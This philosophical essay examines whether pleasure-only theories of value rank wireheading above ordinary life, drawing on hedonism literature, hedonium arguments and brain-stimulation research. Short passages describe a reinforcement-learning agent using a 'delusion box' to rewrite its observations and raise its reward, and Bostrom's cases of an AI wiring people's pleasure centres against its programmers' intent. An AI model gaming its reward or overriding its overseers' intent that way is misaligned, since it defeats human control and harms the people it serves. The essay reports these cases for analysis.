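# Pleasure-Only Theories of Value, Wireheading and the Value of Accurate Knowledge

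## Pleasure-only theories and the kinds of wireheading

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. It is among the oldest doctrines that philosophers still defend. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, traces it to the Indian philosopher Cārvāka, around 600 BCE, and to the Greek philosopher Aristippus. Wireheading is the production of pleasure by acting directly on the mind, for instance by running a current through an electrode in the brain, without any of the events that normally please people. If pleasure is all that counts, someone who lies still under constant stimulation and enjoys it enormously seems to have a better life than almost anyone else. Many people find that very hard to believe. A natural response is to count accurate knowledge of reality as a second good, since the wirehead has so little of it. How well this response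 works depends on the version of hedonism, on what pleasure is, and on the kind of wirehead.

Philosophical hedonists value the pleasure of finding something out or helping a friend, as well as the pleasure of chocolate. They have little in common with the everyday image of a hedonist, which is all parties and hangovers. They can also approve of long-range planning. *Hedonism* (Gregory, 2015) gives the example of someone who works long, miserable hours to pay for an early retirement of peaceful contemplation, and who may be promoting their own well-being very efficiently.

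### What hedonism is a theory of

Philosophers use the word "hedonism" for claims of different strength. Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure is good, and only pain bad, for the person who feels it. Hedonism about value is the view that only pleasure makes the world better and only pain makes it worse. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that we ought to bring about the greatest total balance of pleasure over pain.

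A case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* shows how the views differ. Someone has murdered a child in a small town, and the lack of suspects is causing large-scale violence between ethnic groups. A resident can stop the violence only by publicly executing an innocent friend. Hedonism about well-being is only about who gains and who loses. The friend loses whatever pleasure the remaining years would have held, and the people the rioters would have hurt escape that pain. Hedonism about value implies that the world with the execution is better overall, because it has the better balance of pleasure over pain. Hedonistic utilitarianism implies that the resident ought to execute the friend.

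A person may think that pleasure is the only thing good for people and still think that injustice makes the world worse. Heathwood cites W. D. Ross, who imagined two universes with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable; in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to call the first universe much better. If that judgment is right, the distribution of pleasure has a value of its own. Gregory notes that hedonism about well-being and hedonism about value coincide only on the additional and controversial assumption that all and only well-being has value. Someone who accepts both, and so agrees that the execution would leave the world better, can still hold that nobody may kill an innocent person to improve the world.

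Hedonism about well-being supports at most the conclusion that a wirehead has the best possible life. Whether a world full of wireheads is the best world, and whether we ought to build it, are separate questions.

### Goods in themselves, and theories that look only inward

All these views rest on the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value. A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, apart from what it leads to, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. Money has only instrumental value. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a heap of money would be worthless if nobody ever sold anything.

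Hedonists think knowledge, like money, is valuable only for what it brings about. Knowledge cures diseases, prevents nasty surprises and is often a pleasure to acquire, so a hedonist can value science very highly. Hedonists disagree with pluralists about value, who think there are several basic goods, for example pleasure and knowledge, but the disagreement becomes apparent only in cases where knowledge brings no pleasure. Heathwood describes one such case, in which a person has knowledge, friendship and achievement but is utterly unimpressed by all of them. It can seem rather implausible that these things make the person's life any better, and Heathwood counts that as some evidence for hedonism about well-being.

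In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp suggests a different test: comparing two imagined people with the same net pleasure, only one of whom knows a great deal. The two tests can give different results, because a pluralist may concede that knowledge doesn't benefit someone who gets no enjoyment from it, and still maintain that if two people enjoy life equally, the one who understands more is better off.

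Hedonism about well-being is usually a mental-state theory, on which only how a life feels from the inside matters for well-being. According to Gregory, this means that if two people differ in well-being, their experiences must differ too. Much of hedonism's appeal comes from the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can benefit or harm someone without affecting that person's experience. Gregory imagines a brother who has moved to Australia and whom nobody at home can contact. In one day the brother enjoys a great party, breaks an arm, hears from doctors that he is dying of cancer, and then hears that they can treat it after all. The example is meant to make it seem implausible that these events could repeatedly benefit and harm his sibling at home, who notices nothing. Gregory finds this thought appealing but suspects that it will persuade only those already inclined towards hedonism,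 since anyone who accepts the experience requirement is already most of the way there.

Not every mental-state theory is hedonistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that some philosophers accept the experience requirement but hold that consciousness can be valuable for reasons other than pleasure. Conversely, Fred Feldman has proposed forms of hedonism in which the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether the thing that pleases the person is true. Two people with identical experiences could then differ in well-being, and critics dispute whether such a theory is still hedonism. The difference between hedonism and mental-state theories matters for Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a lifelong, convincing and pleasant illusion. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) observes that many philosophers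 assume the machine refutes all mental-state theories, not just hedonism.

### What pleasure is

On a felt-quality account, pleasure is a particular way of feeling, common to everything we enjoy. An electrode that caused this feeling would therefore be enough to please a person.

The standing objection is that nobody can find a feeling common to all pleasures. Henry Sidgwick looked for one by introspection and reported finding none. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert*, writes that "there simply is no such feeling." One of Feldman's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* discusses, is a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of the salt air and the warmth of the sun on his skin, two sensations that are utterly unlike. Defenders of the felt quality reply that each of the man's pleasures has a sensation as one part and pleasantness as another,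 and that the pleasantness is the same in both. Others treat pleasantness as something like colour, since red and blue are both colours even though they look nothing alike.

Attitudinal accounts explain sensory pleasure by the subject's attitude towards the sensation. Attitudinal pleasure is being pleased that something is so, as distinct from having a pleasant sensation, but Feldman uses it to explain pleasant sensations too. For Feldman, the warmth on the man's skin is a sensory pleasure because, while he feels it, he is pleased that he is feeling it. Heathwood analyses this attitude in terms of desire and belief. A sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants to be having it and believes that they are. Likewise, being pleased that a friend has recovered is wanting the friend to have recovered and believing that they have. To support such accounts, Heathwood asks us to imagine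 a creature that has the supposed special feeling of pleasure but is in no way attracted to it. It would be odd to insist that this creature was enjoying itself.

Attitudes have objects, so attitudinal accounts have trouble explaining euphoria, which often seems to be about nothing. Attitudinalists can answer that its object is merely vague, such as one's life in general or everything at once. Electrically induced bliss is an especially clear example of the problem. If Heathwood's account is right, the stimulation must produce the sensation, a desire for it and a belief that one is having it. A wirehead with no beliefs about the world could still feel bodily bliss but could not be pleased that a friend has recovered. The cases below assume that the stimulation produces real pleasure, whichever account of pleasure is correct.

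Pleasure-only theories also assume that pleasure comes in amounts. Jeremy Bentham, the classical source for this idea, listed several features of a pleasure that a legislator should consider, including its certainty and its tendency to lead to further pleasures. Only two of the listed features, intensity and duration, affect how good a pleasure is in itself for the person who has it.

### Where the word comes from

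Experiments on wireheading began before the word existed. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a bar to send current into their own brains, and science fiction writers soon wrote about people doing the same. The best-known early example is Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers", also published as "Death by Ecstasy". SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* dates it to the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy*. According to the plot summary in SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), a former asteroid miner named Owen Jennison is found dead in an armchair, grinning. He has starved to death over several weeks while an implant in his skull stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain.

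Niven probably did not coin "wirehead" in that story, though he often gets credit for it. A contributor to the online discussion *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed through the text and found "current addiction" instead, then found "wirehead" in Niven's 1973 story "The Defenseless Dead". A second contributor recalled the word from William Burroughs's 1959 novel *Naked Lunch* but gave no passage. This evidence is thin, and the word's origin remains uncertain.

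Computer scientists later borrowed the term for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn to act in whatever way increases a numerical reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an agent with access to a delusion box, a device that lets it rewrite its own observations. The agent can use the box to raise the reward it observes, just as the rat raised its own reward by pressing the bar. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this analogy precise. The analogy is less exact for agents that have no reward signal, but Hibbard thinks the delusion box is still the natural way to extend the idea to them.

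In its broad sense, wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the system that registers it, rather than through the events that system normally responds to. Pleasure and reward are different, however. A reward signal is a number, and a rise in that number has no intrinsic value under any form of hedonism unless something feels pleasure when it happens.

### Six cases

The experience machine is a borderline case under this definition. It simulates events, and the user's pleasure follows in the usual way. For example, a user seems to fall in love and is happy about it. An electrode produces pleasure without simulating any events. It therefore helps to ask of any such state whether the subject is deceived and whether the pleasure responds to anything outside the mind.

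The answers can combine in any way. If a man believed that his stimulated bliss came from the love of a wife who did not exist, he would be deceived, and his pleasure would not be a response to anything. Crisp describes a machine that joins all its users in a single virtual world, where they make choices and have relationships with one another. Users who knew where they were would not be deceived, and much of their pleasure would be a response to other people.

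Six cases are enough for most of the argument. The first is an ordinary life, which serves as the baseline. The second is a life on the experience machine, and the third is a life that feels exactly like the second but takes place in reality. The other three are wireheads. A bare wirehead has constant strong pleasure and no beliefs about the world. An informed wirehead correctly believes that the pleasure comes from direct stimulation. A wired scholar knows a great deal and also has strong pleasure, which comes directly from the stimulation and is unrelated to the knowledge.

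| Case | Pleasure per year (P) | Knowledge per year (K) | Deceived? | Does the pleasure respond to anything outside the mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Experience-machine life | 30 | 1 | Yes | Only to the machine's illusion |
| The same life lived in reality | 30 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Bare wirehead | 100 | 0 | No | No |
| Informed wirehead | 100 | 2 | No | No |
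| Wired scholar | 100 | 10 | No | No |

The numbers are invented to show the structure of the theories. Nobody has measured a year's pleasure at 10, or shown that stimulation could raise it to 100. P and K also have no common unit, so each theory needs a weight for K relative to P, and on hedonism that weight is zero. The machine user keeps one unit of knowledge because some truths, such as those of arithmetic, hold both inside and outside the illusion. The rows for the machine life and its real twin allow Crisp's comparison at equal pleasure, as do the rows for the bare wirehead and the wired scholar.

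We also stipulate that the resources for one ordinary life can sustain 100 wireheads. This doesn't affect how well any single life goes, so it makes no difference to hedonism about well-being. It matters a lot for hedonism about value, because the number of lives affects how much pleasure the world contains. Taking this efficiency to its limit leads to hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources used. Hedonium need not contain anything we would recognise as a person or a life.

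The bare wirehead, like the ordinary person, does not count as deceived, because someone with no beliefs about the world has no false ones. The machine user believes in a marriage and a career that never happened. She is mistaken about nearly everything she cares about, though she still knows slightly more than the bare wirehead. An objection to deception therefore applies to her life but not to the wirehead's, however empty the wirehead's life may seem.

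## Why a theory that counts only pleasure ranks wireheading highly

Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters cannot hold the bare wirehead's ignorance against that life. Three premises lead from there to the conclusion that some wireheaded state is better than any life engaged with the world:

1. A state is as good as its balance of pleasure over pain.
2. How much pleasure a mind has depends on the state that mind is in, not on what caused that state.
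3. Direct causes could produce more pleasure, per year or per unit of resources, than any life engaged with the world.

The first two premises alone imply that direct causes can at least match ordinary life, since in principle they can produce every mental state that ordinary events produce, and many others. Suppose someone has the best afternoon that anyone will ever have. A good enough technology could put another brain into the same state without the events of that afternoon. By the second premise, the copy contains as much pleasure as the original, and by the first, it is just as good.

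With the third premise, the theory ranks wireheading above ordinary life rather than equal to it. If the technology exists, the premise fails only if ordinary life already produces the most pleasant states a mind can be in. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that it does. No intelligent force designed us to feel as much pleasure as possible, and it would be shocking if evolution had arrived at the best design for this by accident.

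The wired scholar has the same 100 units of pleasure as the bare wirehead, so a hedonist about well-being must call their lives equally good and has no reason to prefer the wirehead's ignorance. But if the resources needed to run the scholar's memory and perception could sustain another wirehead instead, a hedonist about value has a reason to leave the scholarship out.

### Denying a premise

Critics usually attack the claim that only the balance of pleasure counts. Most pluralists accept that pleasure is good in itself (Pummer 2017). They can also accept all the argument's premises about causes and technology and still rank the wirehead's life low, if the goods it lacks matter enough.

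Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, denies that only pleasure has value. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than the real thing. Yudkowsky surprised Stock by answering, "I agree that's possible, so I'll make sure never to take them." He grants that people mostly do what makes them happy, but all value reduces to happiness only if happiness is the only thing we ever want for its own sake, which is much harder to show. He also concedes that a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a room nobody enters is worth nothing. In his view, a discovery has its full value only when it is real and someone enjoys it, so joy without the discovery falls short, however intense it is.

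The premise can also be rejected without appealing to truth. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* (2024) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man is happy with his husband, his friends, his career in philosophy and his mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon them all and spend his days reading science, and he would be happier still. The pill would not deceive him. On the paper's view, if he prefers not to take it, taking it could be worse for him, because attitudes that the pill creates should not outweigh the ones he already has. A wirehead's contentment is also an attitude that someone has created. Valuing knowledge would not explain this objection, since the man would know more after taking the pill.

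Hedonists still defend the premise that pleasure is intrinsically good. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette argues that pleasure and intrinsic goodness are conceptually connected.

The second premise is harder to deny. A critic who calls the wirehead's bliss fake probably means that it counts for less, which is a disagreement about value. Feldman's idea of discounting pleasures that rest on falsehoods likewise changes what the pleasure is worth, not how much of it there is. Attitudinal accounts of pleasure also fit the premise, because if a device could produce the belief that a friend has recovered, the pleasure would not require an actual recovery. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that the discovery pill would work, since the mind would look for its accomplishment and find nothing. A pill that also supplied a false memory of the discovery would avoid that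 problem. To reject the premise outright, someone would have to say that two minds could be in exactly the same state while only one of them was enjoying itself.

The third premise is a factual claim. *On the neural computation of utility* supports it, reporting that brain stimulation, unlike natural rewards, does not lose its effect through recent consumption. But people may still tire of constant pleasure. A meditator who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum essay had learned to enter states of intense physical pleasure, but got bored after about ten minutes even though the pleasure was no weaker. This report is evidence against the third premise if the boredom was unpleasant. If it wasn't, the meditator wanted something other than pleasure, which is evidence against the first premise.

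### Ranking wireheading first and recommending it

A hedonist can think that wireheads have the best lives and still tell people not to become wireheads. Suppose a nurse has 10 units of pleasure a year and her work gives 30 patients 5 units each. If she stays unplugged, the total is 10 + 150 = 160. If she plugs in and nobody replaces her, she has 100 units and the patients lose their 150, so the total is 100. Hedonistic utilitarianism implies that she ought to stay unplugged, even though her own life would have ten times as much pleasure if she plugged in. If she had only 18 patients, the two totals would be equal.

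The calculation should count what the patients would lose if she left, not everything she does for them. If a colleague would take over half of the patients, her staying adds only 75 units to her own 10. The total of 85 is less than the 100 from plugging in, so on this theory she ought to plug in.

Altruistic hedonists, who care about everyone's pleasure and not just their own, can use this arithmetic to answer the charge that they must favour wireheading. Someone who knows the truth is better placed to help others than someone living in a fantasy, and a person who really loves a partner will usually treat that partner better than one who pretends. So many cases that seem to show that truth or love matters in itself also involve differences in other people's pleasure. A critic can stipulate that everyone else is provided for, but altruistic hedonists doubt that people can fully accept this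 stipulation, because it conflicts with so much of their experience.

Turchin and a co-author warn that technology for stimulating the reward centre could lower fertility and lead people to neglect themselves, which could contribute to the collapse of civilization or even to extinction. Hedonists who expect future generations to enjoy themselves should want to prevent that, so they have another reason not to wirehead.

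This is a good reply to the charge that hedonists must recommend wireheading today. But it doesn't change the ranking, and it no longer works once other people don't need the help. If machines give the patients everything that the nurse gave them, the comparison is between 10 units of pleasure a year and 100. If the machines can also wire the patients, her concern for them becomes a reason to wire them too, since 31 wireheads have 3,100 units a year, compared with 310 for 31 ordinary people.

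In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" society, where AI could do almost anything better than people can (Hammerton 2024). Wireheading is the fallback for anyone who can't find something else to do. According to the *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss wireheading by reflex, because what disgusts them may be the shabbiness of drugs and other present-day approximations. Good wireheading could combine the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at first glimpsing relativity, all on a walk through the woods.

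Some people would still regard this as cheating, and Bostrom looks for ways to satisfy them. For example, person A could pledge to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, so that B's climb makes a difference to somebody. In effect, this creates a patient so that the nurse has someone to help. A hedonist has no use for the arrangement, because A could be happy whatever B does. Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests rich experiences may make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. Pluralists face the same problem with the wirehead. Until they say how much weight the missing goods have, 100 units of pleasure may outweigh them.

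### From one life to whole futures

The 100 wireheads that could live on the resources of one ordinary life would have 10,000 units of pleasure a year between them, compared with 10 for the ordinary life. Each wirehead has ten times as much pleasure as an ordinary person, and there are a hundred times as many of them. If wireheads felt no better than ordinary people, they would still have 1,000 units between them, and the ordinary life would contain more pleasure only if each wirehead had less than 0.1 units. Doubts about how much wireheads enjoy themselves could easily decide whether one person should become a wirehead, but they matter much less to a hedonist deciding how to use the resources of a galaxy.

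Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, introduced the word "hedonium" in making this argument. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and efficient computers could run minds far more cheaply than bodies do. Shulman's hedonium is computing hardware, and "dolorium" is its counterpart for pain. If a civilization colonized the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on either, all human and animal life would be negligible in the hedonist's sum. The sum would be roughly

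net pleasure ≈ (hedonium × H) − (dolorium × D),

where H and D are the pleasure and pain that each yields per unit of energy.

Shulman assumes by default that H equals D. In animals, pain may reach greater extremes than pleasure because a deadly injury reduces reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it, but someone building hedonium wouldn't have to copy that feature. A commenter objected that pain is easy to induce and pleasure hard, and Shulman answered that this too may be true only of evolved creatures. If H and D are equal, a hedonist would judge the future good on balance as long as it contains more hedonium than dolorium. Another commenter expected little hedonium or dolorium, since beings that use their resources to reproduce would outcompete wireheads. That would make hedonium less likely, but wouldn't reduce its value if somebody built it.

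Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might maximize pleasure. It would first turn matter into the most efficient possible computers and run digital minds on them in states of euphoria. To save resources, it could then leave out memory, sensory perception, language and anything else that pleasure doesn't require, some of which the bare wirehead already lacks. It could also simulate what remains only coarsely, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, and let many minds share most of their machinery.

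Bostrom's AI takes only those shortcuts that leave pleasure intact "according to its definition of pleasure". If the definition is wrong, the AI could fill the universe with hardware that feels nothing, which hedonists would also consider a catastrophe. David Pearce, a philosopher who has argued for decades that biotechnology should abolish suffering, thinks that any digital version would fail in this way. In an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), he says that digital computers cannot support unified minds and therefore cannot feel pleasure or pain. If Pearce is right, hedonium would have to be made of something else, but the argument would still apply to whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

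*Superintelligence* also discusses machines that carry out a well-meant instruction in ways the people who gave it never imagined. A commentary from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, goes through the examples. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains and leave them in endless bliss. The AI may well understand that its programmers wanted something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

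Bostrom presents both the paralysed grins and the electrode-induced bliss as failures. Hedonists can agree about the grins, because a grin isn't a pleasure, but they have much less to say against the electrodes. If the bliss is real and lasting, hedonism about well-being implies that the machine has given people better lives than they had before. To call that a failure, a hedonist would have to object to the side effects or to the AI acting without consent.

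### Happy lives and loose pleasures

The Effective Altruism Forum essay uses this to argue against hedonistic utilitarianism. At present, only creatures with lives feel pleasure, so increasing pleasure requires making some creature's life go better. Advanced technology would make it possible to create more pleasure without doing so. For example, a computer could simulate a man from just before he proposes until his girlfriend accepts, and run the scene in a loop. That would take much less computation than repeatedly simulating their whole relationship.

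Maximizing pleasure might also mean eliminating company. The essay compares simulating people who know one another to running an online game, where the load on the server climbs steeply when many players crowd into one place, because the server has to keep each of them informed about all the others. Simulating a thousand people who know one another likewise takes far more computation than simulating a thousand who each live alone. Even if the solitary people were somewhat less happy, the same hardware might run so many more of them that their total pleasure would be greater. The pleasure that takes the least computation might be one butterfly's experience of sipping nectar, repeated without end, and the essay's author would not want the universe filled with that.

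Hedonists could answer that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require something like a human life. The essay replies with an analogy to gross domestic product. Suppose someone says that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but admits that it would not be worth maximizing if it stopped going along with welfare. That person doesn't really think that GDP is what matters, whether or not GDP and welfare ever diverge. Similarly, anyone who would reject the butterflies if they turned out to be the most efficient source of pleasure already values something besides pleasure. This is a sound argument against hedonists who would reject the butterflies. As the essay admits, it has no force against hedonists who would accept them, and the essay can only call their view "pretty absurd".

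One commenter, a hedonistic utilitarian with some moral uncertainty, called this the most compelling criticism they had come across, but offered two reassurances. First, such hedonists would think for a long time before converting anything, and would not impose a future that their allies reject. Their theory would still rank wireheading highly, however cautiously they acted on it. Second, the commenter expected a mind's pleasure to grow faster than the computing power it uses, so one vast mind would produce more pleasure than many small ones, and the best future would hold interconnected minds with immensely rich experiences. This may be so, but it depends on how pleasure scales with computing power, which nobody has measured. Even then, the minds would have rich experiences only because that happened to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

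Another commenter asked whether happiness matters fundamentally, or only because it makes life better for individuals who themselves matter. On the second view, there is no obvious reason to mass-produce pleasures that belong to nobody. Hedonists about well-being can accept this view, since their theory is about what is good for someone. The essay concedes that its worry disappears if pleasure has to be part of a life, but says a hedonist would then have to explain why lives matter so much if only pleasure matters.

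*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), part of a Forethought essay series on better futures by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues, explains why such disputes could become urgent. Theories of well-being have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education make people better off according to all of them. A civilization that could design its own beings would have to choose between these theories. Filling the future with blissful "happiness machines" might lose almost everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. If only experience matters, though, choosing rich lives full of striving and understanding would waste resources on a tremendous scale.

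The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, then one arrangement of matter is the most efficient, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. Forethought suggests that this arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In our invented figures, a universe of ordinary lives has 10 units for every 10,000 it could have had, so a hedonist of this kind would have to say that it achieves a thousandth of what was possible, however much its inhabitants liked it.

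### Those who welcome the result

Pearce accepts more of this than most people do. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) calls it a "disguised implication" of classical utilitarianism that we should convert the accessible universe into utilitronium, another name for hedonium, using self-copying probes to spread it at close to the speed of light. Pearce suspects that the idea doesn't appeal to people partly because they expect to lose their sense of self. Yet nobody, Pearce argues, regrets that loss during sexual ecstasy or complains that the ecstasy lasts too long. Pearce then asks whether anyone should want a far more intense bliss to stop if it could last for ever.

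Pearce nevertheless doesn't recommend it for us. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who puts preventing suffering before everything else, and so has no obligation to convert a civilization that is already free of pain. Pearce favours "gradients of bliss", a genetic change that would raise everyone's baseline so far that even their worst moments would be better than our best ones. Direct brain stimulation is equally rewarding whatever happens, and Pearce thinks this rules out intelligence, which depends on responding differently to good and bad news.

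Beings of this kind would be only partly wireheads. Biotechnology would set their average level of pleasure, but it would still rise and fall in response to events. If their pleasure ranged from 90 to 100 units and averaged 95, each would have only 5 units less than a bare wirehead and could keep their knowledge, projects and friends. For a single person, that looks like a small loss. But if one such mind takes as many resources as an ordinary life, those resources would produce 95 units of pleasure, whereas hedonium made from them would produce 10,000 or more.

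Pearce suggests a compromise for the classical utilitarian: leave the biosphere, or wherever posthumans live, to minds with gradients of bliss, and convert everything else into utilitronium. Pearce expects that most people wouldn't mind if somebody converted a rock on the far side of the moon. If the inhabited part took up a millionth of the available resources, a hedonist would lose less than a millionth of the possible value. Strict hedonistic utilitarians would still have to count that as a loss, because the inhabited part could hold about a hundred times as much pleasure if it were converted too. They could accept the compromise to secure other people's cooperation, but if they no longer needed that cooperation, their theory would require them to convert the inhabited part as well.

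## Whether the wirehead really has the most pleasure

The bare wirehead's 100 units of pleasure a year are an assumption of the example. The figure seems believable partly because Olds and Milner's rats eagerly stimulated their own brains, and a few human patients later did much the same. But the experimenters mostly measured how hard their subjects would work for the current rather than how much they enjoyed it, which is what matters to a hedonist.

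### Rats at the lever

According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of James Olds (2024), the discovery began when he put a rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it a quarter of a second of current. The rat returned to the spot where it had last felt the current, so Olds repeated the shocks only there. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. The lever delivered only a brief pulse to the septal area, a region deep in the forebrain, and the rats pressed it repeatedly.

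Some rats pressed the lever more than 1,000 times an hour, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, and some chose the current over food. When the experimenters switched it off, the rats pressed a few more times and went to sleep. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, reports that rats in Olds's 1956 work pressed as many as 5,000 times an hour, and that some kept going for 24 hours without rest.

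In 1954 Olds and Milner wrote only that they had perhaps found a system "whose peculiar function is to produce a rewarding effect on behavior". Two years later Olds was writing about "pleasure centers". In his last publication, in 1977, he was more cautious again and called it an unanswered question whether the effects had any common denominator of the kind the word "pleasure" implies.

### What the patients felt

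Unlike rats, people can describe what they feel. In the early 1960s, in one of the first studies of human self-stimulation, the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on two patients who could stimulate their own brains. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* records what they said and concludes that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, so frequent pressing is not enough to infer pleasure.

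Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man called B-19, who had been in and out of hospital with suicidal depression. In 1972 Heath used the man's implant to try to change his sexual orientation. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) counts this among the more distasteful episodes of conversion therapy. B-19 pressed his button up to thousands of times. Heath reported that the current gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", along with a compulsion to masturbate.

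The neuroscientists Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, re-examined this case and noted that the word "pleasure" is Heath's. Heath never quotes B-19 saying that the current felt good, and never describes him exclaiming at it. The current also made B-19 want more sex and more current, rather than taking the place of sex.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a more detailed case. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Soon after the operation she noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. According to the extract reprinted by Mind Hacks, she got the strongest response by running the device continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and adding short bursts at full strength, though these bursts never brought her to orgasm.

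At its worst this went on all day. She neglected her family and stopped washing, and the finger that turned the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She continued despite several episodes of disturbed heart rhythm, and tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. During stimulation in the clinic she described erotic feelings with an undercurrent of anxiety, and a thirst so strong that she drank large amounts of fluid. In the last two years covered by the report, she had frequent anxiety attacks and did almost nothing.

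Her doctors called the response pleasurable, and it probably was, at least at first. But how much she pressed doesn't measure her pleasure, because she pressed most during her worst months. A hedonist who also counted her anxiety and what she lost with her family might well rate those months below an ordinary person's 10 units a year.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge explains such cases by dividing reward into parts that can occur separately. "Liking" is the pleasurable reaction itself. "Wanting", in his technical sense, is a pull that makes something hard to ignore or leave alone. We tend to be drawn to what we enjoy, so the two usually occur together and are easy to mistake for one thing. But an electrode might produce "wanting" without "liking".

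To test this in animals, researchers need a sign of pleasure that is not just a measure of effort, so they use facial expressions. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste sugar, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. Bitter tastes make a rat gape and shake its head. An experimenter can therefore change something in a rat's brain and see whether the rat works harder for sugar, looks as if it enjoys the sugar more, or both.

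Many of these experiments concern dopamine, a chemical messenger that popular accounts equate with pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach report that rats which had lost about 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant pathways still licked their lips at sugar as much as ever. Raising dopamine made rodents work harder for sugar but not like it more. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sweet tastes. Drugs that suppress dopamine can reduce how much people say they want cocaine without reducing how pleasant they say it is.

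In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein did the experiment that bears most directly on wireheading. They stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site where rats will press a lever to receive current. While the current was on, rats ate at least four times as much as normal. But they did not lick their lips more at sugar, as they would be expected to if the current made food tastier, and some gaped and shook their heads as if the sugar were bitter.

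Berridge and Kringelbach admit that this result leaves open whether the current feels wonderful in itself, even if it doesn't make sugar any nicer, so they also looked at reports from patients with modern implants. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens, a small structure at the centre of the brain's reward system, in people with severe depression. One patient noticed no change but remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral and meant to go, which he did the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, after twelve years. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on, and the researchers found no sign of liking.

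This kind of wanting may not even be pleasant. Another woman, with an electrode in a different region, at first tried to kiss people and went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile and believed her sons were plotting to take her money. Berridge and Kringelbach compare wanting without pleasure to the torment of Tantalus, for whom food and drink were always just out of reach.

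This changes how we should read the earlier finding that brain stimulation stays effective however much of it an animal has recently had. Researchers infer that finding from how much work the animal will do for the next pulse. Either a pleasure that never fades or a craving that is never satisfied would explain the result. The distinction between pleasure and craving also holds on attitudinal accounts of pleasure, because wanting the next pulse differs from wanting the sensation one is having now.

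### Evidence that stimulation can please

Berridge and Kringelbach think that most of the published cases of electrode stimulation did not cause much pleasure, but they leave open whether others do. Researchers in their field have found places in the brain where direct intervention seems to increase enjoyment. One of these "hedonic hotspots" takes up roughly a cubic millimetre, about a tenth of the rat's nucleus accumbens. Injecting an opioid drug there at least doubles the lip-licking that sugar produces, whereas injecting the same drug a little further back halves it. Rats also come to prefer the place where they received the hotspot injection.

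*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain's circuitry for liking as smaller and more fragile than its circuitry for wanting, and suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. This difference would also explain why surgeons who put electrodes in reward areas have mostly produced desire rather than pleasure. But someone trying to build a wirehead could target the hotspots in the liking circuitry.

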